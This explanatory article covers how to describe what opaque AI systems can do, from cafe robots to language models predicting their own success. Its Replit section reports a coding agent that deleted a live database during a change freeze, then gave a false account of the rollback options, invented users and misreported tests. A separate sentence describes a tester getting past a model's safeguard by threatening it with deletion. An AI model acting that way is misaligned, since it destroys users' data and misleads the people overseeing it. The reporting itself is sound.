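# Telling users what an opaque AI system can do, and when

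## What does a description of an AI system's abilities contain?

A capability description is a statement of what an AI system can do, the conditions under which it can do it, and the results that may follow. People need one most when the system is opaque, or a "black box", meaning that users can observe its inputs and behaviour but cannot read its inner workings. Most systems built with machine learning are opaque in this sense, and few come with a capability description.

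A robot that serves in a cafe makes a good small example. Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, worked with a simulated robot that carries plates and cans between a counter and some tables. It accepts a command called "pick-item", with a place and an item filled in. Anyone can read the name of the command off the robot's instruction list, but the name gives no hint of when the command works or what else it might do. The researchers' method, which tests the robot from outside, produces a description that fills the gap. In plain words:

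> If the robot's arm is empty, its battery has charge, and the robot and the item are in the same place, the robot can pick the item up. Seven times in ten it ends up holding the item. Two times in ten the battery goes flat and the item stays where it was. One time in ten nothing changes.

The capability is a result that the robot can bring about, in this case picking up the item. The "if" clause gives the conditions of use, and the rest of the sentence lists the possible outcomes with their probabilities. The user asked for only one of those outcomes. The description also depends on a user vocabulary, which is easy to overlook because it is the words themselves. The simulator stores a scene as coordinates and angles, which a waiter can't use, so Verma and colleagues translate each scene into five predicates, concepts that are either true or false of a situation: the arm is empty, the battery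 has charge, the robot is at a certain place, an item is at a certain place, and the robot is holding a certain item. The description can't include whether a glass is wet, because no predicate covers that.

The description lets a waiter work out things that the command's name alone doesn't reveal. Repeating the command makes sense if nothing changed, because all the conditions still hold, but not if the battery went flat, because then one of them fails. Let p be the chance that the robot ends up with the can if the waiter keeps repeating the command without recharging. Then p = 0.7 + 0.1p, which gives p = 7/9, or about 78%, provided that each attempt is independent of the one before. In the other 22% of cases, somebody has to plug the robot in.

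The conditions for some abilities can't be written as a single list joined by "and". *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaning robot that needs its vacuum and either a charged battery or a position at the charger. Half the time, the place ends up clean and the battery flat. A quarter of the time, the place ends up clean and the robot is at the charger. In the remaining quarter, the battery is flat and the place has not been cleaned. In the paper's format, one capability can have several such rules for different starting situations, because a robot that starts in the wrong place has to get to the right one before it can do anything there.

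### Actions and capabilities

The cafe robot's instruction list names results that a person might want. In many systems, each known command does much less. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022) uses a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the hero Link has to defeat the monster Ganon, fetch the key to a door and leave through it. A software agent plays Link by pressing keyboard keys whose effects are known. Some move Link one cell at a time. The E key picks up the door key if Link is next to it, or defeats Ganon if Link is next to Ganon and facing the right way.

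A person could know all of this without knowing whether the agent can beat Ganon from the far side of the board, which depends on whether the agent's planning gets Link there. Verma and colleagues therefore use "action" for the elementary choices, here keystrokes, and "capability" for what the agent achieves by combining them. Two agents with the same keyboard can have quite different capabilities, and a software update can change an agent's capabilities without changing what any key does. Similarly, Bramblett and colleagues point out that a perfect model of a household robot's motor commands would not be enough to determine whether the robot can make coffee.

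Language models are an extreme case because their one basic operation is to score every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and every capability people want from them is built out of that. People disagree about what "can" means here. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI testing, argues that evaluators treat benchmark scores as measurements of capability without specifying which capability they mean. Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model has the capability to do a task when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

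The word "reliably" excludes luck. A program that outputs random tokens will sometimes produce the correct answer to a sum, but that doesn't mean it can do arithmetic. Harding and Sharadin also exclude coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is not evidence that the model can add. They distinguish competence, which is having the ability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. A language model may fail at a problem under one wording and solve it under another, so one failure does not prove that it lacks the ability.

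That last distinction is philosophically sound, but it can mislead users. Someone who never finds the right wording can't benefit from a competence that only experts can bring out. So a description for users should include the wording among the conditions of use, like the robot's battery.

### Neighbouring kinds of statement

A capability description differs from an explanation of a decision, though people often ask for an "explanation" of an AI system when they want a capability description. An explanation of a decision concerns one output, such as why a robot took this plate and left that one. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for sorting out such terms, calls a result explainable to the extent that somebody can give an account of that output which answers a particular question for a particular audience. Such an account usually comes after the event, whereas users want to know beforehand what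 the system can do. The US standards agency NIST (2021) separated the two in its principles for explainable AI. One principle is that a system should give reasons for its outcomes. Another, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only under the conditions its designers built it for, and only when its confidence in its output is high enough. A capability description is much closer to the "knowledge limits" principle.

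A capability description also differs from an account of inner workings, which covers the system's parts and how they produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on neural networks' mechanisms, describes a tester who gets a forbidden request past a model's safeguard by threatening the model with deletion. The tester learns something useful, but not which component failed or how to repair it. A capability description has the same weakness. The cafe owner can learn from it that the robot's battery goes flat in two attempts out of ten, but the engineer still has to find out why. The owner doesn't need to know why to decide whether to send the robot to table four.

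The most important distinction in practice is between what a system can do and what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call the second a propensity. Their example is a system that assigns staff to tasks, which may be able to find the best allocation but still produce poor ones because it favours one gender or age group. In their model, more of a capability never hurts, but a propensity can be harmful when it is either too strong or too weak. For example, a system that is too risk-averse fails to act, and one that is not risk-averse enough takes bad risks. How much of a tendency is harmless depends on the task. Suppose a system favours red and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even the slightest preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds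 $200, only a strong preference does.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted success better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. So even a faultless capability description does not account for all of a system's behaviour. The cafe robot's description, for example, gives probabilities that apply when somebody gives the command, but it does not cover how often the robot would pick things up unasked.

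### Who needs one, and for what

Verma and colleagues imagine an elderly couple with a household robot that adapts to their home. The couple have to decide which chores to hand over and what to check before giving an order, so the conditions of use matter most to them. A cafe owner thinking of buying the robot looks first at the 0.7 and the 0.2, compares them with the figures for a rival product or a human waiter, and may well decide not to buy. The operator on shift already has the robot and uses the same lines to decide when to repeat a command, charge the battery or step in.

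A regulator decides whether a firm may deploy the system, and with what restrictions. For this decision, the unwanted outcomes matter more than the wanted one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the same ability matters to a different degree in healthcare than in recommending entertainment. How reliable a system must be to count as "can" also varies. A cafe owner may call 70% too unreliable, but Harding and Sharadin observe that with something like hate speech a single success may be cause for concern. A description that gives the probability lets readers choose their own threshold, which is one good reason to prefer it to a bare "can" or "cannot".

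### How to judge a description

Verma and colleagues check a description against the system one transition at a time, where a transition is a situation, a command and the situation that follows. A description is sound if the system can produce every transition the description allows, and complete if the description allows every transition the system can produce. Removing "the battery has charge" from the robot's conditions makes the description unsound, because it then allows pick-ups with a dead battery. Removing the flat battery from the outcomes makes it incomplete. Adding an invented condition, such as "the item is a can" for a robot that also lifts plates, also makes it incomplete, because it rules out things the robot can do.

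Either standard is easy to meet alone, since a blank page is sound and "anything may happen" is complete. Nobody has a full list of what an opaque system can do, only records of what it did in tests. Bramblett and colleagues point out that requiring soundness against the records alone would be too strict, because any description that generalises allows transitions that nobody has observed yet. They therefore ask for completeness against the records, and for soundness only against the system's true behaviour.

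Both standards ignore how likely an outcome is. Suppose a brochure gave the pick-up probabilities as 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. It would list exactly the right outcomes and still badly mislead the buyer. Verma and colleagues measure this kind of error by variational distance, the average gap between the true and the described probability:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,c,s')\in D}\left|P_{\text{true}}(s'\mid s,c)-P_{\text{described}}(s'\mid s,c)\right|$$

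Here D is a set of test transitions. In each one, s is the situation before the command c, and s′ is the situation after it. If D contains each of the three outcomes once, the brochure's gaps are 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, so δ is about 0.13, compared with 0 for a perfect description.

Often the user has only a probability of success for each task, not a full list of outcomes. Such forecasts can be judged by two further standards, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and what happens. In the medical example of *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, 30% of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 30% risk have the event. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the tasks that will succeed than to those that will fail. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver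 operating characteristic curve), which is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher forecast, with a tie counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The table compares three ways of forecasting ten pick-up orders, of which seven succeed and three fail. A successful order earns the cafe a dollar and a failed one costs it three, so accepting an order pays only if its chance of success is above 75%. The last column shows what the cafe earns if it trusts the forecasts.

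| Forecast | The seven successes | The three failures | Average forecast | AUROC | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.7 each | 0.7 each | 0.70 | 0.50 | $0 |
| Inflated | 0.99 each | 0.90 each | 0.96 | 1.00 | −$2 |
| Graded | four at 0.8, three at 0.6 | one at 0.8, two at 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.62 | +$1 |

The flat forecast is calibrated, since seven orders in ten succeed, but it doesn't distinguish good orders from bad ones, so the cafe declines them all and earns nothing. The inflated forecast ranks the orders perfectly, but the cafe loses money on it because orders with a stated 90% chance of success fail every time. The graded forecast ranks the orders much less accurately than the inflated one, but it is calibrated. Four of the five orders at 0.8 succeed, as do three of the five at 0.6, and the cafe makes a profit only with this forecast.

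An inflated forecast is easier to fix than a flat one. Once the cafe notices that 0.90 means failure, it can move its cut-off above 0.90 and earn the full seven dollars. Relabelling can't help a flat forecast, because it doesn't distinguish between orders. Until someone makes the correction, though, good ranking offers no protection. *Beyond AUC*, a guide to prediction models for cancer doctors, warns against clinical use of a model that ranks well but is poorly calibrated and brings no net benefit. Good ranking with poor calibration is common in language models. For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most still ranked the tasks better than chance. The newest models tested, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet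 4.5, have since had successors.

A good forecast can have a low AUROC, because the same system may succeed at a task today and fail at it tomorrow. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore distinguish confidence in one answer from the probability that a fresh attempt at the task will succeed. They use the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and result, and prove that the expected score against single attempts equals the score against the true success rates plus the variance of the outcomes. The flat forecast scores 0.21 on the ten orders. If every order really has a 70% chance of success, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3, also 0.21, so the whole score comes from chance and the forecast could not be better. But if all three failures involved wet glasses, the forecast is missing a condition that somebody could have found.

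Finally, the reader has to understand the description. *GFGE* treats understanding as a matter of degree that depends on the recipient and the context, and NIST asks for explanations that individual users can understand. An engineer can read the cafe robot's abilities in the planning language that Verma and colleagues use, but a waiter needs them in English. Even then, the waiter might take "has charge" to mean a full battery, while the program that evaluates the predicate might accept any charge at all. One way to check the waiter's understanding is to show them a robot with a flat battery next to a full table and ask what will happen if someone gives the command.

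## Why do learned systems come without a description of their abilities?

A classical planning program comes with a description of what it can do because it can't run without one. For each action, its designers write down the conditions the action needs and the effects it has, usually in a notation descended from STRIPS, a planning system of 1971. For a cafe robot, an engineer might write that "lift" requires an empty arm and an item within reach, and results in the arm holding the item. Given a goal, the program searches for a chain of actions in which the effects of earlier actions satisfy the conditions of later ones. Anyone can find out what the robot can do by reading the description, or by setting a goal and seeing whether the program finds a plan. The description may be wrong. If the engineer forgot that the gripper slips on wet glass, the robot will try to lift wet glasses and drop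 them, but the engineer can then correct the written conditions for "lift".

A learned policy doesn't include a description of what the system can do. In their work on the Zelda game, Verma and colleagues define a policy as a function Π: S → A, which gives the action to take in each situation to move toward a goal. In a robot controlled by a neural network, this function is a very large set of numbers, and its output might be how far to turn each joint. No part of it has the form "if the arm is empty, the robot can lift the can". The function also returns an action whether or not any action would help. If someone glues a can to the table, the network still outputs joint movements, whereas a planner with a correct description would find no plan and report failure.

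### Training and design

Training doesn't produce a description of a system's abilities, because developers score what the system does. They reward results in reinforcement learning, likeness to a demonstration in imitation learning, and a high probability for the token that came next in the main phase of training a language model. A robot that lifts 700 cans out of 1,000 gets the same reward whether or not anything in its network corresponds to its 70% success rate.

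Scoring can even discourage a system from admitting its limits. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know", so any chance of being right makes guessing the better strategy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by three OpenAI researchers and the computer scientist Santosh Vempala, concluded that most mainstream evaluations reward guessing, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Says Models Programmed To Make Stuff Up Instead of Admitting Ignorance*.

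Developers who want a system to report on itself have to train it to do so. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior* describes one attempt. After a task, the model produces a "confession" that explains how it did the work and usually admits any misconduct. Each confession covers only the task just finished.

Agents built around language models have the same gap in their design. They usually run a model in a loop with planning, memory, tools and control flow (which decides what step comes next and when to stop). *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) argues that these four components leave out a layer that estimates what the system doesn't know and uses the estimate to steer the whole run. Loops in which the agent reviews its work and tries again come closest, but they usually revise one answer without changing the rest of the run.

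The designers of a learned system often couldn't write a description of its abilities. Someone who builds a can-lifting robot at least knows that it is supposed to lift cans. The developer of a general language model chooses text, a network and an objective, none of which lists abilities such as translating Welsh or repairing a database query. People discover those abilities by trying the model. A list of training tasks wouldn't be an accurate description either, because a system may fail to master some of them and may manage tasks that nobody trained it on. Verma and colleagues note that even with much narrower systems, such as programs that play Atari games, the limits are not always clear to experts. Users have more trouble finding the limits because they often don't know which questions would reveal them.

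### What a language model has to go on

A user can ask a language model what it can do, but the text it learned from can't include the results of evaluating the finished model. Those results come only after training has fixed the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

A model's answer about its own abilities has to come from somewhere else. The training text contains a great deal about earlier systems, including complaints about failures that a newer model may not share. The developer may also have trained the model on some statements about itself, but had to write them before the final tests. The instructions that accompany a conversation are more promising, because the developer can add test results to them without changing the weights. Training the model on the results instead would change the weights, so the results would strictly describe the previous version.

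Tools make it even harder to describe a system's abilities in advance. A company may connect a model to a search engine, a customer database or a robot arm a year after training ended, which can give the combined system abilities that the model alone never had. The model's answers about these abilities depend on whether somebody has described the tools correctly in its instructions.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model can't look inward to explain itself. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts more text. If it has no access to facts about its weights, its training data or the computation behind the first answer, the explanation can't reflect them. Sarkar's example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT,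 which replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases.

The argument is about explaining outputs, but it applies to abilities too, since "I can do that" is also predicted text. It is weaker than Sarkar's title suggests, because it depends entirely on that "if". Upreti and colleagues cite evidence that models' stated confidence correlates with whether they are right, and that models can partly monitor their own internal activity. Some information about competence evidently reaches the output, but how much has to be measured. However, a model could not learn about a newly installed tool through introspection alone.

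### The Replit case

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app by giving plain-English instructions to Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent replied, according to posts quoted in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, did not support databases. The agent was wrong, and the rollback worked.

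The deletion and the false statement were both failures, but only the statement wrongly described a capability. It could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, since a user who believed it would have given up on recoverable data. The news site The Stack blamed the uproar partly on Lemkin's "blithe acceptance" of what the agent had written. That seems harsh, since the agent was the part of the product he was supposed to talk to.

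Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or been unaware of the recovery options. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave an explanation closer to the second. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes him as saying that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs".

The product's history fits this explanation. On 16 May 2025, two months before the incident, Replit (2025) announced a feature called "time travel" for moving through a project's past versions. Soto (2025), writing for Neon, the firm that supplied the databases, explains in *Replit App History* that Replit could already roll back code, but each saved checkpoint now included the state of the database as well. So the agent's answer about rollback in July roughly matched the product as it had been in April. A model trained on text from before the change would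 have learned only the old answer. This explanation is an inference that nobody at Replit confirmed. The agent may instead have made up its answer, since it had also filled the app with 4,000 fictional users and misreported test results.

Soto's article contains enough information for a correct description. The user can restore code and data together if a checkpoint exists from before the damage and falls within the period for which Neon keeps the history, typically up to seven days. The agent only needed to state these two conditions, and the information had been public for two months.

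Masad promised a fix that forces the agent to search Replit's documentation. The agent would then answer from a text that people can update instead of from its weights, which is sensible, but somebody has to keep the text current. According to Replit's more recent documentation, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and restoring a live database requires a separate procedure. The agent's reply was wrong in July 2025, but it would now be nearly right for a user who accepts the default settings.

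### Does a capable agent contain a model anyway?

There is a serious argument that a capable system must contain more description than this implies, because acting well seems to require predicting what actions will do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads, and to Edward Tolman, who showed in 1948 that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued the opposite in 1991, saying that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without an internal one.

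Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the first view in *General agents contain world models*. By a world model they mean an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, which give the chance P that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states, at least two actions and constant transition probabilities, where every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state, makes no random choices and accepts goals made up of sub-goals in sequence, including either-or goals.

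The theorem also assumes competence. For every goal with up to n sub-goals in a row, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most:

$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof shows how to extract the estimate by offering the agent bets. Suppose that when a robot closes its gripper on a can, it gets hold of the can 80% of the time, and that it can always put the can back and try again. A tester who doesn't know this success rate offers the robot a choice of two goals for ten attempts: turn left first and then get hold of the can at most r times, or turn right first and then get hold of it more than r times. The robot's first turn shows which goal it is pursuing, so the tester doesn't have to watch the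 attempts.

The tester then raises r from zero. When r is 7, "more than seven" has a 68% chance and "at most seven" only 32%, so an optimal robot turns right. When r is 8, "at most eight" has a 62% chance and the robot turns left. The tester can infer from the switch at 8 that the gripper's success rate lies between about 0.74 and 0.84. With a hundred attempts instead of ten, the range shrinks to about one percentage point.

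The error bound allows for a suboptimal robot that switches too early or too late. Ten attempts amount to 21 sub-goals, one for the first turn and two for each attempt. If the robot achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of that length, the estimate is within about 13 percentage points of the truth. With a hundred attempts, it is within about 4. Longer goals can also make up for a much lower success rate, since a hundred attempts give an estimate within about 13 points even if the robot achieves only a tenth of the best possible rate.

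Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that broke their assumptions, which they trained on increasing amounts of experience in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error of the extracted model was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at the rate one would expect from the theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that see only part of the state, although random choices make the estimate less accurate.

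Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next step without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. For agents with longer horizons, though, the theorem is strong evidence against Brooks. The AI researcher Yann LeCun believes that language models lack world models in principle. The theorem doesn't settle that dispute, because someone would first have to show that a given language model meets the competence condition.

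That condition is also the main reason the theorem doesn't provide a capability description. "Achieves every goal of up to n steps at no less than 1 − δ times the best possible rate" is already a very demanding claim about what the agent can do. The theorem starts from that claim and derives facts about the environment, so a buyer who wants to know whether the robot can clear a table has to establish what the theorem assumes.

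The extracted model also describes what the available actions do, not what the agent can achieve with them. The gripper's 80% depends on the gripper and the cans, so it would be the same for any policy that controlled the same arm. In the Zelda game, the method would recover what each key does, which was already known. A perfect planner could use the extracted model to work out the best result anyone could achieve with those keys, but this agent may fall well short of it.

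The bound is also weak for rare events, which matter a great deal to a regulator. If closing the gripper shatters a glass once in a thousand times, the bound for the better robot over a hundred attempts is about 0.003, three times the true probability. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem even if its choices reveal nothing useful about breakages.

The agent also cannot report the model. Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's choices encode it, not that the agent plans with it or knows what it contains. To extract the model, an outsider has to put the bets to the agent in a formal language of goals, which few products accept, and repeat them for each transition. The test environment had 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions, whereas a cafe seen through a camera has more states than anyone could list.

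Finally, the extracted model is a table of numbers. A line might give the chance that action 3 in state 7 leads to state 12. Before a waiter could use the table, somebody would have to work out which states count as "the arm is empty" and which as "the robot is holding the can".

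## Can a language model predict which tasks it will complete?

One way to get a capability description from a language model is to show it individual tasks and ask how likely it is to succeed at each. Its estimate before starting a task is its in-advance confidence, and its estimate after producing an answer is its after-the-fact confidence. A user needs in-advance confidence to decide whether to hand over a task, and after-the-fact confidence to decide whether to check the result. Before starting, the model has only the task to go on, whereas a finished answer may contain visible mistakes, so a model that is good at spotting mistakes in its finished answers may still be bad at predicting them.

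It is hard to collect advance confidence estimates from models that reason before they reply, because such a model can solve the task in its hidden reasoning and then report on a solution it already has. Barkan and colleagues turned hidden reasoning off in two of their three experiments for this reason. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), whose models include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, instead told the model not to solve the problem but to think briefly about how many steps it needs and how an attempt might fail. It is hard to check whether a model follows this instruction.

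### Three experiments with programming tasks

In Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, which used 1,140 Python tasks, the models were overconfident even though the prompt warned that wrongly predicting success would lead to "a very costly mistake". The researchers compared models within the Llama, GPT and Claude families. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in general ability, and the models seemed to get better at ranking tasks. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, though several of them ranked tasks better than most Claude models did.

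In the second experiment, a model received nine offers of work in a row, each a Python task that paid a dollar for a correct solution and cost a dollar for a wrong one. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined, with earlier offers and results still in view. The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each model went through all 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Half the tasks across these sequences were solvable, so accepting every offer earned nothing on average, as did declining every offer.

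Suppose a model estimates its chance of success at 0.8 on contracts where the true chance is 0.5. It values each contract at 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60, so it accepts all nine and expects to make $5.40. On average it makes nothing, because each contract is really worth 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $1 = $0. A perfect forecaster would accept only the solvable half and make $4.50 on average. With these even stakes, overconfidence costs only the missed profit. If a failure cost three dollars, as in the cafe, the same model would still estimate a profit of 20 cents on each contract but would lose an average of one dollar on each.

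Some models became more careful after failures. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 hardly changed and still earned roughly nothing. The models whose profits rose most had become only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, but profit also depends on how readily a model accepts offers. If a model accepts a share *a* of the solvable tasks and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per offer is (*a* − *b*)/2 dollars. A model that accepts 98% of the solvable tasks and 90% of the unsolvable ones makes four cents per offer. If it ranked the tasks the same way but required more confidence before accepting one, it might accept 65% and 35%, and make 15 cents.

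Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' choices were approximately rational given their stated estimates. Nearly every decision fitted a threshold, with the model accepting above it and declining below it. With even stakes, an agent that cared only about average profit would set the threshold at 0.5, but all the models behaved as if they disliked risk. For example, if a model is indifferent at 0.8 and a dollar's gain counts as 1, then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × *u* = 0, so a dollar's loss counts as *u* = −4. This calculation takes the stated estimates at face value. A model that was neutral about risk would make the same choices if it treated a stated 80% as roughly a 50% chance, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

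The choice of tasks also limits the result because it excludes the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed. A model would need information about itself to predict its success on those tasks. It could do well on the rest by judging how difficult tasks are in general.

The third experiment used 500 software-repair tasks, of which 499 ran. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, had up to 70 tool calls per task to fix a fault in an existing program, and re-estimated their chance of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models got better at first at ranking tasks by likelihood of success, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to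 complete. Their ranking then became worse than it was at the start, as their confidence slowly rose on tasks they failed too. Most of the OpenAI models ranked tasks better as they went along. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than models without it.

### Newer models and longer tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three newer models similar questions about 100 harder repair tasks. A separate run of the same model made each estimate. Before the repair attempt, the estimating model could read the program but not run or change it. Afterwards, it saw the proposed repair, and in one version the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating. The table shows average estimates, with AUROC in brackets.

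| Model | True success rate | Before the work | After the work | After a bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Seeing the repair did not improve the ranking and may have made it worse, though with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking repair is too reassuring. In one task involving a browser's dark mode, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk, which was that it would have to know an exact setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy repair, but the repair failed.

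Asking another company's model would not have helped much. Before the work, the three models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. Estimates made during the work were no more reliable. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, on tasks that succeeded as well as on tasks that failed. The Sonnet models in the earlier experiment grew more confident as they worked, so a change in confidence in either direction is not a reliable reason to stop.

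*Last Step Matters* (2026) found that GLM-4.7, when asked during a task, predicted its own success better on command-line tasks (AUROC 0.66 to 0.72) than on research tasks (0.56 to 0.62). A likely reason is that a bad change to a file can spoil all the work that follows, while a web search that finds nothing does no lasting damage.

Overconfidence persisted in later models, but not in all of them. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models for advance estimates on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. *AgentTime* (2026) asked coding agents what score their programs would get on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for some runs that earned less than 50. Claude Opus 5, the clearest exception, mostly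 underestimated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It still missed its worst failures. On one large program, both it and GPT-5.6 Sol guessed around 70%, and the true scores were 7% and 14.5%. The agents were judging their own results, so their guesses are little evidence of whether Opus 5 could have picked out the hard programs beforehand.

The same caution applies to *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. After each answer, the researchers asked the model how confident it was, and then whether it knew how to solve the problem. The median model scored well below the weakest of three human groups on metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and self-awareness. Part of the self-awareness gap comes from a different skill, recognising one's own writing, for which the researchers fixed the human score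 at 100% after a pilot test.

An agent can also fail because the task is impossible. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a task is feasible from whether the agent can solve it. One example task is to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 impossible tasks, but it also stopped, gave the right reason and avoided making up a result in only 26. This contrasts with the orderly choices in the contract experiment, where the model was explicitly asked whether to accept or decline each offer. An agent in the middle of a job has to raise that question unprompted.

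Chen and colleagues then searched for better instructions and control software around the model. On the tasks used in the search, the rate of correct stopping rose from 45% to 94%. A similar search on shop-assistant tasks left the rate of correct stopping at 25% on new impossible tasks and reduced success on new feasible tasks from 59% to 28%.

### Reading a forecast from inside the model

A model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to whether its answer will be right, even when its network contains better information. Researchers test this with probes. As a language model reads a question, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers, taken before the model starts to answer, to predict whether the answer will be right.

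Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built one of the simplest kinds. They let a model answer thousands of trivia questions, graded the answers, and averaged the activations separately for right and wrong answers. The difference between the two averages, *w* = μ_right − μ_wrong, is a direction in the space of activations. A new question with activations *h* gets the score

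$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where μ is the midpoint between the averages. The further a question lies towards the right answers, the higher its score. The table gives AUROC for the largest of their six models, Llama 3.3 70B. The last column is for a classifier that learned from the same graded trivia answers but saw only the text of the questions.

| Questions | Stated in advance | Probe | Text-only classifier |
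|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Simple sums | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The probe, trained only on trivia, also worked on questions about cities, medals and sums. It did no better than chance on word problems, which take several steps of reasoning. Stated confidence was close to useless in some of the smaller models. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level, on four of the six question sets.

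The probe learned from thousands of graded answers, while the model gave its stated figures without any, so the gap between them is not enough to conclude that the model has the information and fails to report it. On trivia, the text-only classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so much of what the probe detects there may be question difficulty. The probe's advantage on new subjects, where the text-only classifier did much worse, is better evidence that the information is inside the model.

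Yang and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They ran each question 100 times to estimate the model's true success rate, and used graded examples both to train the probe and to correct the model's stated confidence. Without the correction, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence did worse than random numbers on three of seven question sets. The correction lowered its Brier score (lower is better) on a set of competition mathematics problems from 0.41 to 0.13, but the probe scored 0.06. Qwen3-8B therefore seemed to hold some information internally that its stated confidence left out. For gpt-oss-20b, however, the corrected stated confidence beat the probe on most of the sets. The model may have worked on the problems while composing its estimate, which a probe cannot do.

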